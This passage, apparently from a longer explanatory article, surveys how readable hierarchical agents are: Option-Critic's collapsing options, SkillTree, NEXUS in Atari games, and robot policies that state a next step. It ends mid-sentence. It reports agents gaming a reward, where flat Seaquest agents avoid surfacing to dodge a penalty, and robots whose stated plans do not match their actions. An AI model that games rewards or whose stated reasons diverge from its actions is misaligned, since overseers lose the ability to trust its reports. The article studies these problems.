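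An agent restricted to skills can't fall back on primitive actions. When Cupiał and colleagues removed groups of skills from the library, performance generally fell less for agents that also had primitive actions. Having both cost 2.3 times as much as having skills alone, and it adds steps with no stated purpose to the trace, like the Minecraft agent's direct actions.

Cupiał and colleagues suggest that language models could write and repair such skills themselves. Astra did something similar on the way to its win, writing all the software it used to play, including helper programs for the tedious parts. People can read that code in a way they can't read a neural network's weights, but Kenny, who set up the attempt, admits to not having read it.

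## Skills the agent discovers for itself, which have no names

People had to write a reward or a program for each of the named NetHack skills. An agent can instead discover its own skills, which are numbered rather than named. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method for this, Option-Critic. The designers choose how many options the agent will have, and the agent learns everything else from the task reward. Option-Critic failed on Jiang and colleagues' ball-arranging tasks, but a lot of later work builds on it.

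### One reward for everything

Option-Critic learns each option's policy and termination condition β together with the high-level policy. It also learns two estimates of future reward. Q(s, o) is the estimate for continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) is the estimate for choosing an option afresh there. After every primitive action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It corrects its estimates, using the reward it has just received.
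2. It shifts the running option's policy toward actions with high estimates.
3. It raises or lowers the running option's β, depending on whether stopping looks better than continuing.
4. If the option ends, the high-level policy picks again, usually taking the option with the highest Q.

The third step follows from the value of arriving in a new state s′ while option o is running:

U(o, s′) = (1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β V(s′)

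Suppose continuing is worth 4.9 and choosing afresh is worth 5.0. The expected value is 4.92 with β = 0.2 and 4.93 with β = 0.3, so training raises β. If continuing were worth more, training would lower β. The difference between the two values, Q − V, is called the advantage.

All of these quantities are estimates of reward, and the reward depends only on what the agent does. The agent would get the same reward if the labels of options 1 and 2 were swapped throughout, or if it took the same actions but changed options halfway across a room instead of at the door. Training therefore does not favor a division into skills that a person could describe.

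Agents sometimes discover skills that a person can name. Bacon and colleagues tested their method in Four Rooms, a small grid of rooms connected by doorways. The learned skills, called options, were more likely to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as important. The agent learned about as fast as flat agents and recovered faster when the goal moved. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, an agent with two options used one for going up and the other for going down. "Up" and "down" are reasonable names, but a reader couldn't tell from them why the submarine was moving, for example whether it was surfacing for air or chasing an enemy. Bacon and colleagues offer this reading only for the two-option agent, while their main Atari results came from agents with eight options.

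### How learned skills degenerate

Options often shrink until each lasts a single step. In Atari games, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, found that β, the probability that an option ends at a given step, soon rose to 100% unless they did something to prevent it. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why. No option in state s can be worth more than V(s), the value of the best option there, so an option's advantage (its value minus V(s)) is never positive. Training therefore raises β wherever another option looks better and never lowers it again. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, point out that noise in the value estimates is enough to make another option look better, which can happen in almost any state over a long training run.

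One option can also take over the whole task. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, describe roughly this process:

1. One option looks slightly better than the others, perhaps by luck.
2. The others tend to end quickly, and the high-level policy picks the better one.
3. That option gets most of the practice, so it improves while the others stay poor.
4. Its lead grows until the agent hardly uses anything else.

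When agents were trained with two options on simulated robots, only one remained in regular use. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that an agent becomes flat again at either extreme of option length. With one-step options, the high-level policy is in effect choosing primitive actions, and with one endless option it has nothing to choose.

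The third failure is overlap, where several options learn much the same behaviour. Liu and Jing measured something close to this in Four Rooms, where they could calculate the right actions for every square. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in 59% of squares, because its policy had committed to the first action that looked good and stopped exploring. With eight options instead of one, each was still wrong about as often, but all eight were wrong together in only 4% of squares. The extra options acted as backups for the same behaviour, since their errors fell in different squares.

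Liu and Jing then forced every option to end after one step. The average number of steps to the goal still fell from 963 with one option to 122 with eight, compared with 117 when the agent learned when to end each option. Skills that last several steps therefore contributed almost nothing to the improvement. Having several options wasn't necessary either, since an agent with a single option that occasionally tried a random action during training needed only 37 steps.

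Someone reading the trace could mistake a change from option 3 to option 5 for a new stage of the task, when option 3 may only be stuck in that square. The change may not even be an improvement, because with eight options, the high-level policy preferred a stuck option in 43% of squares even though a working one was available.

### What the remedies do for a reader

Harb and colleagues penalise the agent by a small amount η whenever an option ends, so the termination probability β rises only where the current option is worse than a fresh choice by more than η. They argue that longer options are easier to interpret because they compress information. In Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the penalty made options end only at certain intersections, where the player has to decide which way to go, instead of at every step. This is an improvement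 because a reader of the trace can see when the agent makes a decision, but the trace still identifies the options only by colour, without naming them.

The right cost is hard to find. In the game Hero, the agent scored 2,625 without a cost, 20,100 with one version of the cost and 0 with another. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several ways of setting it in Four Rooms. A "flexible" cost charges most for options that end early. Their own "opportunity" cost depends on how much better the current option is than the best alternative, and is zero if it is no better. These are averages per episode for agents with four options:

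| Cost for ending an option | Steps to goal | Endings | Changes to another option | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed (0.01) | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Flexible | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The flexible cost gives the shortest trace, about two lines per episode, but the agent takes 2.6 times as many steps as it does without a cost. On such a small grid, an option that lasts 27 steps is also close to doing the whole task by itself, so fixing one failure has led to another. The opportunity cost gives the best routes, with options that last only three steps. Ammoura and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that the options have specialised in any meaningful way.

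Harutyunyan and colleagues stop using the task reward to train β. They train each option to end in as few places as possible, by minimising the entropy of its final state:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that always ends in the same square has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally likely to end in any of four squares has an entropy of about 1.39. In a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved among eight locations, this method produced options that ended mostly in small areas. Options trained with a penalty for switching tended to end either everywhere or nowhere.

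This is probably the most useful of these remedies for a reader. If option 2 nearly always ends at the north doorway, someone can name it "go to the north doorway" and predict where the agent will be when it next makes a choice. But the training objective doesn't favour doorways over other squares, so an option might always end in the middle of a room, at a spot with no obvious name.

Kamat and Precup reward the agent for having options that act differently in the same state, and make options more likely to end where they differ more than usual. On the simulated robots, the agent then kept using both options and scored well above Option-Critic. Kamat and Precup call the resulting options interpretable. The options should at least be easier to tell apart, but two options can differ, for example in stride length, without either having a purpose that someone could put into words.

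*Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) blames the collapse on training with a single task, which an agent can solve without options. It trains a few options on a larger number of tasks, so the agent has to end and recombine them. This should also help an observer, who can watch the same option in several tasks and look for what stays the same. (Designers can also keep skills apart by giving each its own reward, as in SOL.)

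Liu and Jing call the existing remedies stopgaps because the remedies keep β low without removing what raises it. That seems right for the switching cost but less so for Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, which does not use reward to train β. Liu and Jing leave open whether their proof extends to methods that change the objective.

### SkillTree: numbered skills and readable choices

In all of these methods, the high-level policy still chooses options by comparing learned estimates, so the reasons for its choices are hidden. Wen, Li and colleagues, in *SkillTree*, a paper from the AAAI 2025 conference, use a decision tree for this part. Their skills come from recordings of a simulated robot arm:

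1. The algorithm cuts the recordings into segments of ten steps. One network turns each segment into a vector, and the algorithm replaces this vector with the nearest one in a table of 16 (eight in one environment). A second network learns to reproduce the segment's actions from the table vector and the current state. It becomes the low-level policy, and the positions in the table become the skill numbers.
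2. With the low-level policy frozen, reinforcement learning trains a "soft" decision tree to pick a skill number every ten steps. Each branching point in this tree uses a weighted sum of all the measurements, which is hard to read.
3. The researchers run this agent for 1,000 episodes, keep the more successful ones and fit an ordinary decision tree to them. Each branching point now compares a single measurement with a threshold.

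The ordinary tree replaces the soft one, so a reader sees the rules the robot uses rather than a post-hoc copy.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In two kitchen tasks, the arm has to complete four subtasks in order, such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle, turning on a burner and switching on a light. CALVIN has four similar subtasks, including opening a drawer, and in the office task the arm puts objects into containers. The scores are average numbers of completed subtasks:

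| Policy | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office | Leaves in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, continuous skills | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 | – |
| Neural, numbered skills | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 | – |
| Decision tree without skills | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949–998 |
| SkillTree, soft tree | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, final tree | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

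A flat neural policy that first imitated the recordings and then trained on the task reward completed almost nothing. The tree without skills also did much worse than SkillTree, so a small tree seems to be enough when it chooses among ready-made skills. The comparison with the neural hierarchies is less clear, because SkillTree's final tree learned only from the better episodes, which helped a lot in CALVIN, and no neural policy in the results had the same advantage. In the kitchens, the differences between SkillTree and the best neural policy are smaller than the reported variation. It's safer to say that making the choices readable reduced performance little or not at all than to say that it improved performance.

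The tree sizes mostly reflect limits that the researchers set. A tree with six levels of questions can have at most 64 leaves, and one with ten levels can have at most 1,024, so both kinds of tree were nearly as large as they could be. A better guide to readability is a smaller tree from the first kitchen task, which had only three levels, and so at most eight leaves, but still completed 3.03 subtasks on average.

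### How a numbered skill gets its meaning

A person can follow SkillTree's three questions to see exactly which measurements led the agent to choose, say, skill 7. The measurements have names such as "qpos_obj_10", so the person also needs a list of what they stand for. Someone still has to find out what skill 7 does. The Minecraft agent had the opposite problem, since its phrases were clear but its reasons for choosing them were hidden.

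Wen and colleagues made the agent use a single skill throughout each episode and recorded how often each of the 16 skills completed each of seven kitchen subtasks. They also plotted the skill numbers from one successful episode alongside the subtasks that the arm completed. The same number often appeared several times in a row while the arm worked on a subtask, which they take as a sign of stable skills.

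Both are sensible ways to start, but neither establishes what a skill's number means. A skill that switches on the light only when the arm is already nearby could fail every time if run from the start. A skill that moves the arm from the kettle to the burner would complete no subtask, though the agent might depend on it. A single successful episode can't show whether the numbers mean the same thing when the robot fails, which is when someone is most likely to consult them.

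A skill's meaning can also change. The low-level policy takes the current state as input, so the same skill may open the microwave from one position and push the kettle from another. Stage 2 freezes the low-level policy but keeps training the vectors in the table, so a name given to skill 7 after stage 1 might be wrong by the end. Training on a new task could change the skill's meaning again.

Checking the names would take two people. One could name the skills from half of the episodes, and the other could use those names to predict the arm's next subtask in the rest, including episodes with the objects in unfamiliar places. Wen and colleagues' two figures don't include such a test. In their 2024 preprint, they acknowledged that the low-level policy "still lacks explainability". The published version omits this limitation, although the low-level policy is still a neural network.

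Until someone has done that work, a trace might read "7, 7, 7, 2". The reader can tell that the agent used one skill for 30 steps and then switched to another, but not what either skill does. If skills 7 and 2 overlap, as Option-Critic's options often do, the robot's behaviour may hardly have changed.

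## Atari games: readable rules that choose among neural skills

NEXUS, a hierarchical agent for Atari games, is an attempt to provide both readable rules for choosing skills, which the Minecraft agent lacks, and names for those skills, which SkillTree lacks. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) named the skills and, in the most readable version of NEXUS, wrote the high-level policy as a few lines of ordinary code. The skills are still neural networks.

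The two main test games are Seaquest and Kangaroo. In Seaquest, a submarine has to shoot sharks and enemy submarines, pick up divers, and surface before its oxygen runs out. It can carry six divers and should surface when it is full. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey at the top while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts.

Both games let an agent earn points without doing what the manual asks. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) explain in *BlendRL* that surfacing without any divers in Seaquest brings a penalty, so flat neural agents learn to stay down and shoot sharks, and never refill their oxygen. Emunds and colleagues therefore report the number of divers collected and the share of platforms reached as well as the score.

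### Objects, skills and rewards

NEXUS works from a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen image. The list makes it easy to write a condition such as "an enemy is within 40 pixels", which would be very hard to state using raw pixels.

In Seaquest, NEXUS has three skills, each with its own network and its own reward:

- "Rescue divers" earns reward when the number of divers on board goes up.
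- "Surface" earns 0.1 for refilling the oxygen.
- "Fight enemies" earns 1 when the game score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life.

The language model GPT-4o drafted the skills and rewards from the game's manual, and the researchers then revised them.

All three networks learn from every step, whichever skill is in control. If the submarine refills its oxygen while "fight" is running, the "surface" network can learn from that. A skill can therefore keep improving even if the high-level policy rarely picks it. One way discovered skills collapse is that rarely picked skills stop improving.

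The skills' names don't match their rewards exactly. "Fight" earns reward for any rise in the score, including points for delivering divers. It also has to learn to dodge, because the researchers dropped a separate skill GPT-4o had proposed for avoiding obstacles and moved the penalty for dying into "fight". So a submarine fleeing from a shark may well be running "fight", much as the NetHack agent used "Health" for cautious training.

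### Three ways to choose a skill

The three versions of NEXUS differ in their high-level policy. The neural version learns a function Q(s, skill), which estimates the future game score from using each skill in the current state, and picks the skill with the highest estimate. A reader can see the name of the chosen skill but not why the policy chose it.

The rule-based version has no learned function at this level. In Seaquest, it goes through these rules in order:

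1. If oxygen is low or there are six divers on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue.
4. Otherwise, fight.

In the mixed version, the rules only decide which skills are allowed, and a learned function picks among them:

skill = the allowed skill with the highest Q(s, skill)

"Fight" is always allowed, "rescue" is allowed when a diver is available, and "surface" is allowed when oxygen is low or six divers are on board.

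Suppose the oxygen reading is 50, two divers are on board, a shark is 30 pixels away and no other diver is in sight. Oxygen counts as low below 10, and an enemy counts as close within 40 pixels. The submarine fights in both versions. In the rule-based version, both conditions of rule 1 fail and rule 2 applies. In the mixed version, "fight" is the only allowed skill. In both cases, the reader can work out the choice from the rules alone.

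Now suppose the oxygen reading is 8 and everything else is the same. The rule-based version surfaces after a single check, regardless of the shark. The mixed version allows both "surface" and "fight", so the choice depends on the values from the learned function. If those values are 410 for surfacing and 450 for fighting (invented numbers), the submarine fights, and the rules don't explain why fighting has the higher value.

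Emunds and colleagues show a similar case, in which the mixed version fights even though a diver is available. They write that the reason is "likely" that the diver is near the enemy. This explanation sounds reasonable, but they are guessing about a neural network they trained themselves.

Such choices are common. In Seaquest, the mixed version ran "rescue" in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it, so the rules must have allowed it in about two-thirds of all steps. Since "fight" is always allowed, the learned function had at least two options in those steps, and the rules alone determined the skill in at most about a third of steps.

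When the researchers replaced the learned choices with random choices among the allowed skills, each kept for at least 20 steps, performance dropped notably in both games, with the larger drop in Seaquest.

In all three versions, the high-level policy chooses a skill again at every time step. A shark that drifts back and forth across the 40-pixel line could make the rule-based agent alternate between "fight" and "rescue", so its trace may be long and switch skills often. But each line of the trace has an exact reason, which was not true of any of the earlier agents with named skills and neural high-level policies. A person can also change the agent's priorities by swapping two rules, although this may put a skill in control in situations where it has had little training.

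### Counting rules and checks

To measure how readable the rules are, Emunds and colleagues compare NEXUS with NUDGE, a flat policy made entirely of rules. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced NUDGE in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. One of its rules for Seaquest is, in effect, "fire right if the submarine faces right and a visible enemy is to the right at the same depth". NUDGE uses a trained neural policy to find promising rules, then learns a weight for each. At every step, it calculates how well each rule's conditions hold and turns the weighted results into probabilities for the primitive actions.

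These are the figures for Seaquest, where a predicate is a single condition such as "oxygen is low":

| Policy | Rules | Predicates | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rule-based | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that someone reads the rules from the top and stops at the first one that applies. For NUDGE, stopping at rule 1 takes one check, at rule 3 six, and at rule 16 all 46. The average over the 16 rules is 377/16, or 23.56 checks. For rule-based NEXUS, the four possible outcomes take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3.

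However, as Delfosse and colleagues describe NUDGE, all the rules contribute to each decision, not just the first one that applies, so reproducing a decision would take all 46 checks and some arithmetic. The averages also treat every outcome as equally common, whereas *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), the source of the measure, averages over real example inputs.

A much bigger problem is that the two policies' rules cover different parts of the decision. NUDGE's rules lead from the objects to a primitive action, while NEXUS's rules only choose a skill such as "fight". A neural network then chooses "fire" or "left", and the table leaves out its three layers of 64 units and thousands of multiplications. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover only the rules. These figures can be misleading, because the mixed version has the lowest numbers in the table only because its learned function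 isn't counted either, and its choices are harder to explain than those of the rule-based version.

Kohler and colleagues argue that policies must be written out in the same plain form before anyone compares their size. If every part of NEXUS were written out this way, NEXUS would be far larger than NUDGE.

Grouping NUDGE's 16 rules by purpose would also make it look shorter. Two rules are about surfacing, six about aiming and firing, four about evading and four about reaching divers. With these four headings, its top level would be about as brief as NEXUS's, and a reader could still look up the rules under each one. Even then, the reader couldn't always predict the action, because the rules for evading an enemy upward and downward have identical conditions. The learned weights determine which way the submarine is more likely to go.

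A flat set of rules can also be short. Shindo and colleagues ran NUDGE with six rules in Seaquest and three in Kangaroo. The Kangaroo rules amount to walking left or right to a ladder and climbing it.

The stronger argument for neural skills is that short, readable policies have played Seaquest badly. The six-rule NUDGE policy, which had no rule for shooting, scored 64 points, while random play scored about 216. Kohler and colleagues distilled neural networks into small policies, including decision trees, but none could solve the game, whose object list contains 180 numbers. A designer who wants a readable policy that also plays Seaquest well may therefore have to use a neural network for steering and shooting.

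### Scores with and without enemies

In ordinary Seaquest, the three versions of NEXUS had average scores between 2,101 and 2,229. Two flat neural agents, trained with the standard algorithms PQN and PPO, averaged 1,361 and 915. All five agents took lists of objects as input.

Emunds and colleagues then removed all the threats from both games without retraining the agents. This should make the games easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested similar simplifications on 15 Atari games. People's scores rose sharply in 11 of them, but the neural agents mostly got worse, and even the most robust lost more than half its performance in 10 games. In Pong, for example, agents learn to watch the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, so they play badly when the opponent stands still.

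The results below include BlendRL, Shindo and colleagues' own agent. At every step, it mixes the action probabilities from a set of rules with those from a neural network:

π(a | s) = β π_neural(a | s) + (1 − β) π_rules(a | s)

The weight β is high when an enemy is close and low otherwise. Both parts output primitive actions, so BlendRL is a flat policy.

| Policy | Type | Divers in Seaquest | Divers without threats | Kangaroo level completed | Completed without threats |
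|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Flat, neural | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | Flat, neural | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | Hierarchical | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, rule-based | Hierarchical | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | Hierarchical | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | Flat, rules | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | Flat, rules and neural | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

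(Figures above 100% presumably come from agents that finished the level and started another.)

In Seaquest without threats, the neural version of NEXUS scored 0 points, as did PPO and PQN. It still collected some divers, so it presumably failed to deliver a full load. The mixed version scored 2,483 and the rule-based version 9,417. All three versions have two levels and the same separate rewards for their skills, so the difference has to come from the rules, which contain knowledge from the game's manual about when to collect divers and when to surface.

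Emunds and colleagues suggest that the rules help by switching off skills that are no longer needed. This fits the rule-based version, which goes after divers whenever no enemy is close, better than the mixed version, where "fight" is always allowed, even when no enemies are present. The learned function had only been used with enemies around and may have kept choosing "fight" too often, which would explain why the mixed version collected far fewer divers than the rule-based one.

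In Kangaroo, by contrast, the rule-based version lost more than the neural version when the threats disappeared (32 percentage points against 12), although the neural results varied a lot between runs. The mixed version lost about 14 but still got furthest. In a third game, Crafter, all three versions did as well as before or better without the need to drink. So the rules made a very large difference in one game, but the experiments don't show that a neural hierarchy is always fragile.

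BlendRL's results also suggest that the knowledge in the rules matters more for robustness than the hierarchy does. BlendRL has no named skills, yet it collected more divers than any version of NEXUS and got further in Kangaroo, with and without threats. Its results in Seaquest without threats varied widely (55.6 divers, with a standard deviation of 43). Emunds and colleagues attribute the success of BlendRL and NUDGE in the simplified games to their extensive hand-written logic. That seems right, but NEXUS's shorter rules are also prior knowledge.

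A readable policy doesn't provide the same protection. SCoBots, another flat agent, learns decision trees over objects, which a patient person can read, yet it scored 0 in both games without threats. A learned tree can contain the same shortcuts as a neural network, though a person has some chance of finding them in the tree.

There is stronger evidence that the hierarchy improves performance in the ordinary games. Emunds and colleagues trained flat PQN agents on NEXUS's skill rewards in three ways, with equal weights, with weights suggested by a language model, and with the rule-based policy switching between rewards during play. All three agents did much worse than NEXUS. They learned individual skills, such as surfacing, but failed to combine them. One possible reason is that a flat agent has to weigh a reward of 0.1 for refilling its oxygen against a reward of 1 for a rise in the score,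 while NEXUS's "surface" network never faces that trade-off.

In Seaquest, however, NEXUS also outperformed a hierarchical baseline without separate skill rewards, so two levels were not enough by themselves. In the NetHack experiments, the hierarchy likewise helped only when combined with rewards that people had chosen.

### What people have to supply

NEXUS needs an accurate list of objects, which the researchers took directly from the game software. To imitate an imperfect detector, they left objects off the list 10% of the time and added random errors to the objects' properties, including their positions. In Seaquest, all versions did significantly worse when these errors were introduced only after training, although the two with rules still rescued relatively many divers. When the errors were also present during training, performance fell only a little. In Kangaroo, introducing errors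 after training unexpectedly improved the results.

The method also needed more manual work than "LLM-generated" might suggest. For Seaquest, the researchers removed one of GPT-4o's four skills, rewrote the rewards for the other three, set the thresholds and changed the order of the rules. They wrote all the skill rewards for Crafter and the mixed version's rules for every game by hand.

Someone has to check the code GPT-4o writes. Its draft calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number in the water, so with no divers in the water, it would have treated the submarine as full and sent it to the surface. The final reward for collecting divers uses the game's own count. A mistake like this is easy to find in a few lines of code, but only if the reader checks how "six divers on board" is calculated instead of trusting the name.

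### Three levels of transparency

Emunds and colleagues are unusually precise about what NEXUS explains. They describe three levels, from the most transparent to the least:

1. The choice of skill. In the rule-based version, a reader can trace every choice to a single rule. In the mixed version, the rules show which skills were possible, but a learned function makes the final choice when there are several.
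2. The purpose of each skill. The reward function is readable code, so a person can check what the skill earned reward for in training.
3. The choice of primitive actions within a skill, which remains neural.

The NEXUS researchers conclude that their claims concern "why a skill is selected and what it is trained to achieve", and not how the agent carries it out. This is a precise account of what such a policy explains, and it claims much less than "inherently interpretable". The word "trained" matters because a skill may fail or find an unexpected way to earn its reward. The researchers leave testing whether people understand NEXUS to future work, so the only evidence that it is readable is the code and the counts.

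When the oxygen reading is 8 and a shark is 30 pixels away, a reader of the rule-based version knows that the submarine is surfacing because its oxygen is low, and that training rewarded this skill for refilling the oxygen. The neural network at the third level determines whether the submarine steers around the shark or into it.

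## Robots that state their next step before moving

In NEXUS, switching from "fight" to "surface" puts a different network in control of the submarine, so the choice of skill is bound to affect its actions. In many robots, the link between the chosen step and the movement is weaker, and researchers have begun to measure its strength.

These robots run on vision-language-action models, which are policies built on a model pretrained on images and text. A flat one takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, while a hierarchical one first states its next step. The model in *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, writes a subtask such as "pick up the cutting board" and then outputs a short run of movements for it. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), RT-H instead describes a motion, such as "move arm forward", and SuSIE generates a picture of the goal.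 The survey adds that reasoning inside a single policy does not necessarily make it hierarchical, because the low-level policy must also take the stated step as its target.

Most of these models learn by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. People steer a robot through each task many times, and the model learns to match their actions. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) calls this behavioural cloning. It involves no trial and error, so these robots provide no evidence on whether a hierarchy helps an agent explore. They are relevant here because they have the same structure as the earlier agents. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write their robot's subgoals as formal options. A small network supplies the termination condition by estimating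 when a subgoal such as "pick up spoon" is complete.

### What the robot gains

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, describe a household robot with two levels. Leaving out a label for the type of robot, their equations are:

(M_t, z_t) = μ(ℓ, M_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, o_t)

movements = π(o_t, s_t, z_t)

The high-level policy μ takes the instruction ℓ, a memory M of what the robot has done, the previous subtask and the current images o. It updates the memory and writes the subtask z. The low-level policy π takes the images, the robot's posture s and the subtask.

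Because π accepts any sentence, Cai and colleagues could also give it the whole instruction, which turns the system into a flat policy with the same low-level network. These are the successes in ten trials of each task:

| Task | Whole instruction | One subtask at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 4 | 5 |
| Prepare ingredients | 2 | 4 |
| Cook tomato and egg | 0 | 4 |
| Make milk tea | 5 | 5 |

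Overall, success rose from 27.5% to 45%. The largest gain was in the cooking task, where the robot has to add salt once. Salt barely changes the camera image, so policies without a high-level planner tended to add it repeatedly or skip it. The hierarchical system kept a record of adding the salt. That advantage comes from memory, so a flat policy with the same memory might have done as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

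Park, Yoon and colleagues found no clear gain from hierarchy alone. In two simulated tasks, plugging in chargers and packing a drawer, the flat model π0 succeeded 48% and 68% of the time. A simple hierarchical version that learned only from successful demonstrations reached 49% and 62%. Success rose to 61% and 75% when the high-level policy also used failed demonstrations to learn which subgoals were likely to fail, and searched for a plan that avoided them. A flat π0 that used the failures in a different way fell to 30% and 51%. The hierarchy seems to have helped mainly by making it possible to use the information about failures well.

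Cai and colleagues' system has an optional search that gives a partial view of why it chose a subtask. When the high-level policy has high uncertainty, it proposes several subtasks, generates a picture of how each would turn out and scores the results. The robot made milk tea in seven of ten trials with the search, compared with five without it. A person could inspect the alternatives and their scores, but another neural network makes the final choice and may write a subtask that was not among them.

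### Erasing the plan

None of these success rates shows whether a robot's movements depend on the step it states. Xie and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on their own adaptation of π0.5. Its high-level policy, which has a language model of about two billion parameters, plans up to seven waypoints, each consisting of a target position, a gripper setting and a duration. The low-level policy, a network with 300 million parameters, refines random noise into a sequence of movements.

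Here are the formulas for the two measures described earlier, sensitivity (S) and utility (U):

S = (typical change in the movements when only the waypoint changes) / (typical change when only the noise changes)

U = success rate with the plan − success rate with the targets erased

"Typical" means the median over 64 stretches of movement, and U is in percentage points. To erase a target, the researchers replace it with the arm's current position, which is in effect an instruction to stay there.

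Erasing the target changed the movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise did. The low-level policy responded more to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image had 281% of the effect of redrawing the noise, swapping the instruction had 158%, and lengthening the waypoint's duration by four time steps had 19%.

The utility test used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tabletop tasks in a simulator. Over 500 episodes, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with its plan and equally often with the targets erased, so U was zero. The robot was like the plant-watering agent that still walks to the plant after someone changes its label to "go to the front door".

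As in many robot systems, the low-level policy also sees the camera images and the instruction, so it can match the demonstrations without using the plan. If the hand is above a bowl and the instruction is to put the bowl on the stove, the next movement is fairly clear, so the waypoint adds little. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when each situation in the training data leads to only one target. The lower levels of the Minecraft agent couldn't ignore their instructions in this way, because they never received the original task.

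Someone watching might still have been able to use the ignored waypoints to predict where the arm would go, since both levels learned from the same demonstrations. But even a sensible waypoint would not have explained the arm's movement, and correcting a wrong one would not have changed it.

### Making the low-level policy use it

Xie and colleagues tried to fix this by feeding the target into every layer of the low-level policy, but the robot became far too dependent on its waypoints. The distance from the current position to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the network is learning to produce, so the network could do well in training by dividing that distance into steps, without using information about the scene.

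Their repair keeps the extra route but limits it. The target reaches every layer only during the early, coarse part of turning noise into movements. In training, they also add random errors to the target and, 15% of the time, replace it with a signal that means "no target". The network then has to check the target against the images. These are the results on LIBERO-Long:

| | Original | Unlimited route | Repaired |
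|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the target | 0.6% | 348% | 42.6% |
| Response to images, relative to the original | 100% | 27% | 82% |
| Success rate | 91.0% | 15% | 96.2% |
| Points lost when targets are erased | 0.0 | 14 | 7.4 |

The robot in the middle column followed its waypoints closely. It succeeded in few episodes, and nearly all of those successes depended on the waypoints. In every episode it failed, it ran out of time.

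The repaired robot also did better than the released π0.5, which has no waypoints and scored 92.4%. So the plan became useful, although most of the robot's successes still didn't require it, since it would have succeeded in about 89% of episodes with the targets erased. The 7.4-point drop combines two effects, because erasing a target both removes the right position and supplies a wrong one. Using the "no target" signal from training would have been a cleaner test.

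Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between training runs. In 60 trials with a real two-armed robot, the repaired version succeeded 51 times and the unrepaired one 46 times, a difference too small to show which is better.

### What planning costs in time

A robot can also be left standing still while it plans. The first version of Xie and colleagues' planner produced its waypoints one number at a time. In the simulator, each waypoint has eight values, so seven waypoints took 56 passes through the large language model, plus one to read the images and instruction. On the real robot, which has more joints, the maximum was 120 passes.

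A complete request there took 1,266 milliseconds, including 1,094 for the plan, and produced about half a second of movement. The arms were idle 71% of the time.

The researchers then changed the planner to produce a whole waypoint in each pass. This cut the maximum number of passes from 57 to 8 in the simulator, and from 120 to 8 on the robot. Planning time fell to 125 milliseconds, and the arms moved 66% of the time instead of 29%. Most of the remaining delay came from the low-level policy. Before the repair described above, the faster planner lowered the average success rate in the simulator from 96.7% to 95.9%.

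The faster planner also made it easier to see when a plan had ended. In recordings that neither planner had trained on, it marked 61% of the 270 true endings, while the slower planner marked none. Someone reading the slower planner's output would have had to work out from the video when the robot was finished.

Another way to save time is to plan less often. *Physical AI* describes HiRT, in which a large model updates its guidance slowly while a smaller policy controls the robot at a higher rate. This doubled the control frequency and raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75%. The drawback for someone reading the guidance is that even the latest version may describe a scene that has since changed.

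### A correct plan and the wrong object

A robot can also state the right step and then do something else. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 that writes its full plan, what it has done, and what it needs to do next. In one example, it writes that the next step is to pick up the alphabet soup, but the hand grasps the cream cheese.

In one test on familiar tasks, the written plans were correct 100% of the time, and most failures came from the movements. Someone reading only the plans could not have detected these failures. Imitation again helps explain this, because the training compares movements with demonstrations and does not check whether they achieve the written step.

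Wu and colleagues added a check that runs before the robot moves:

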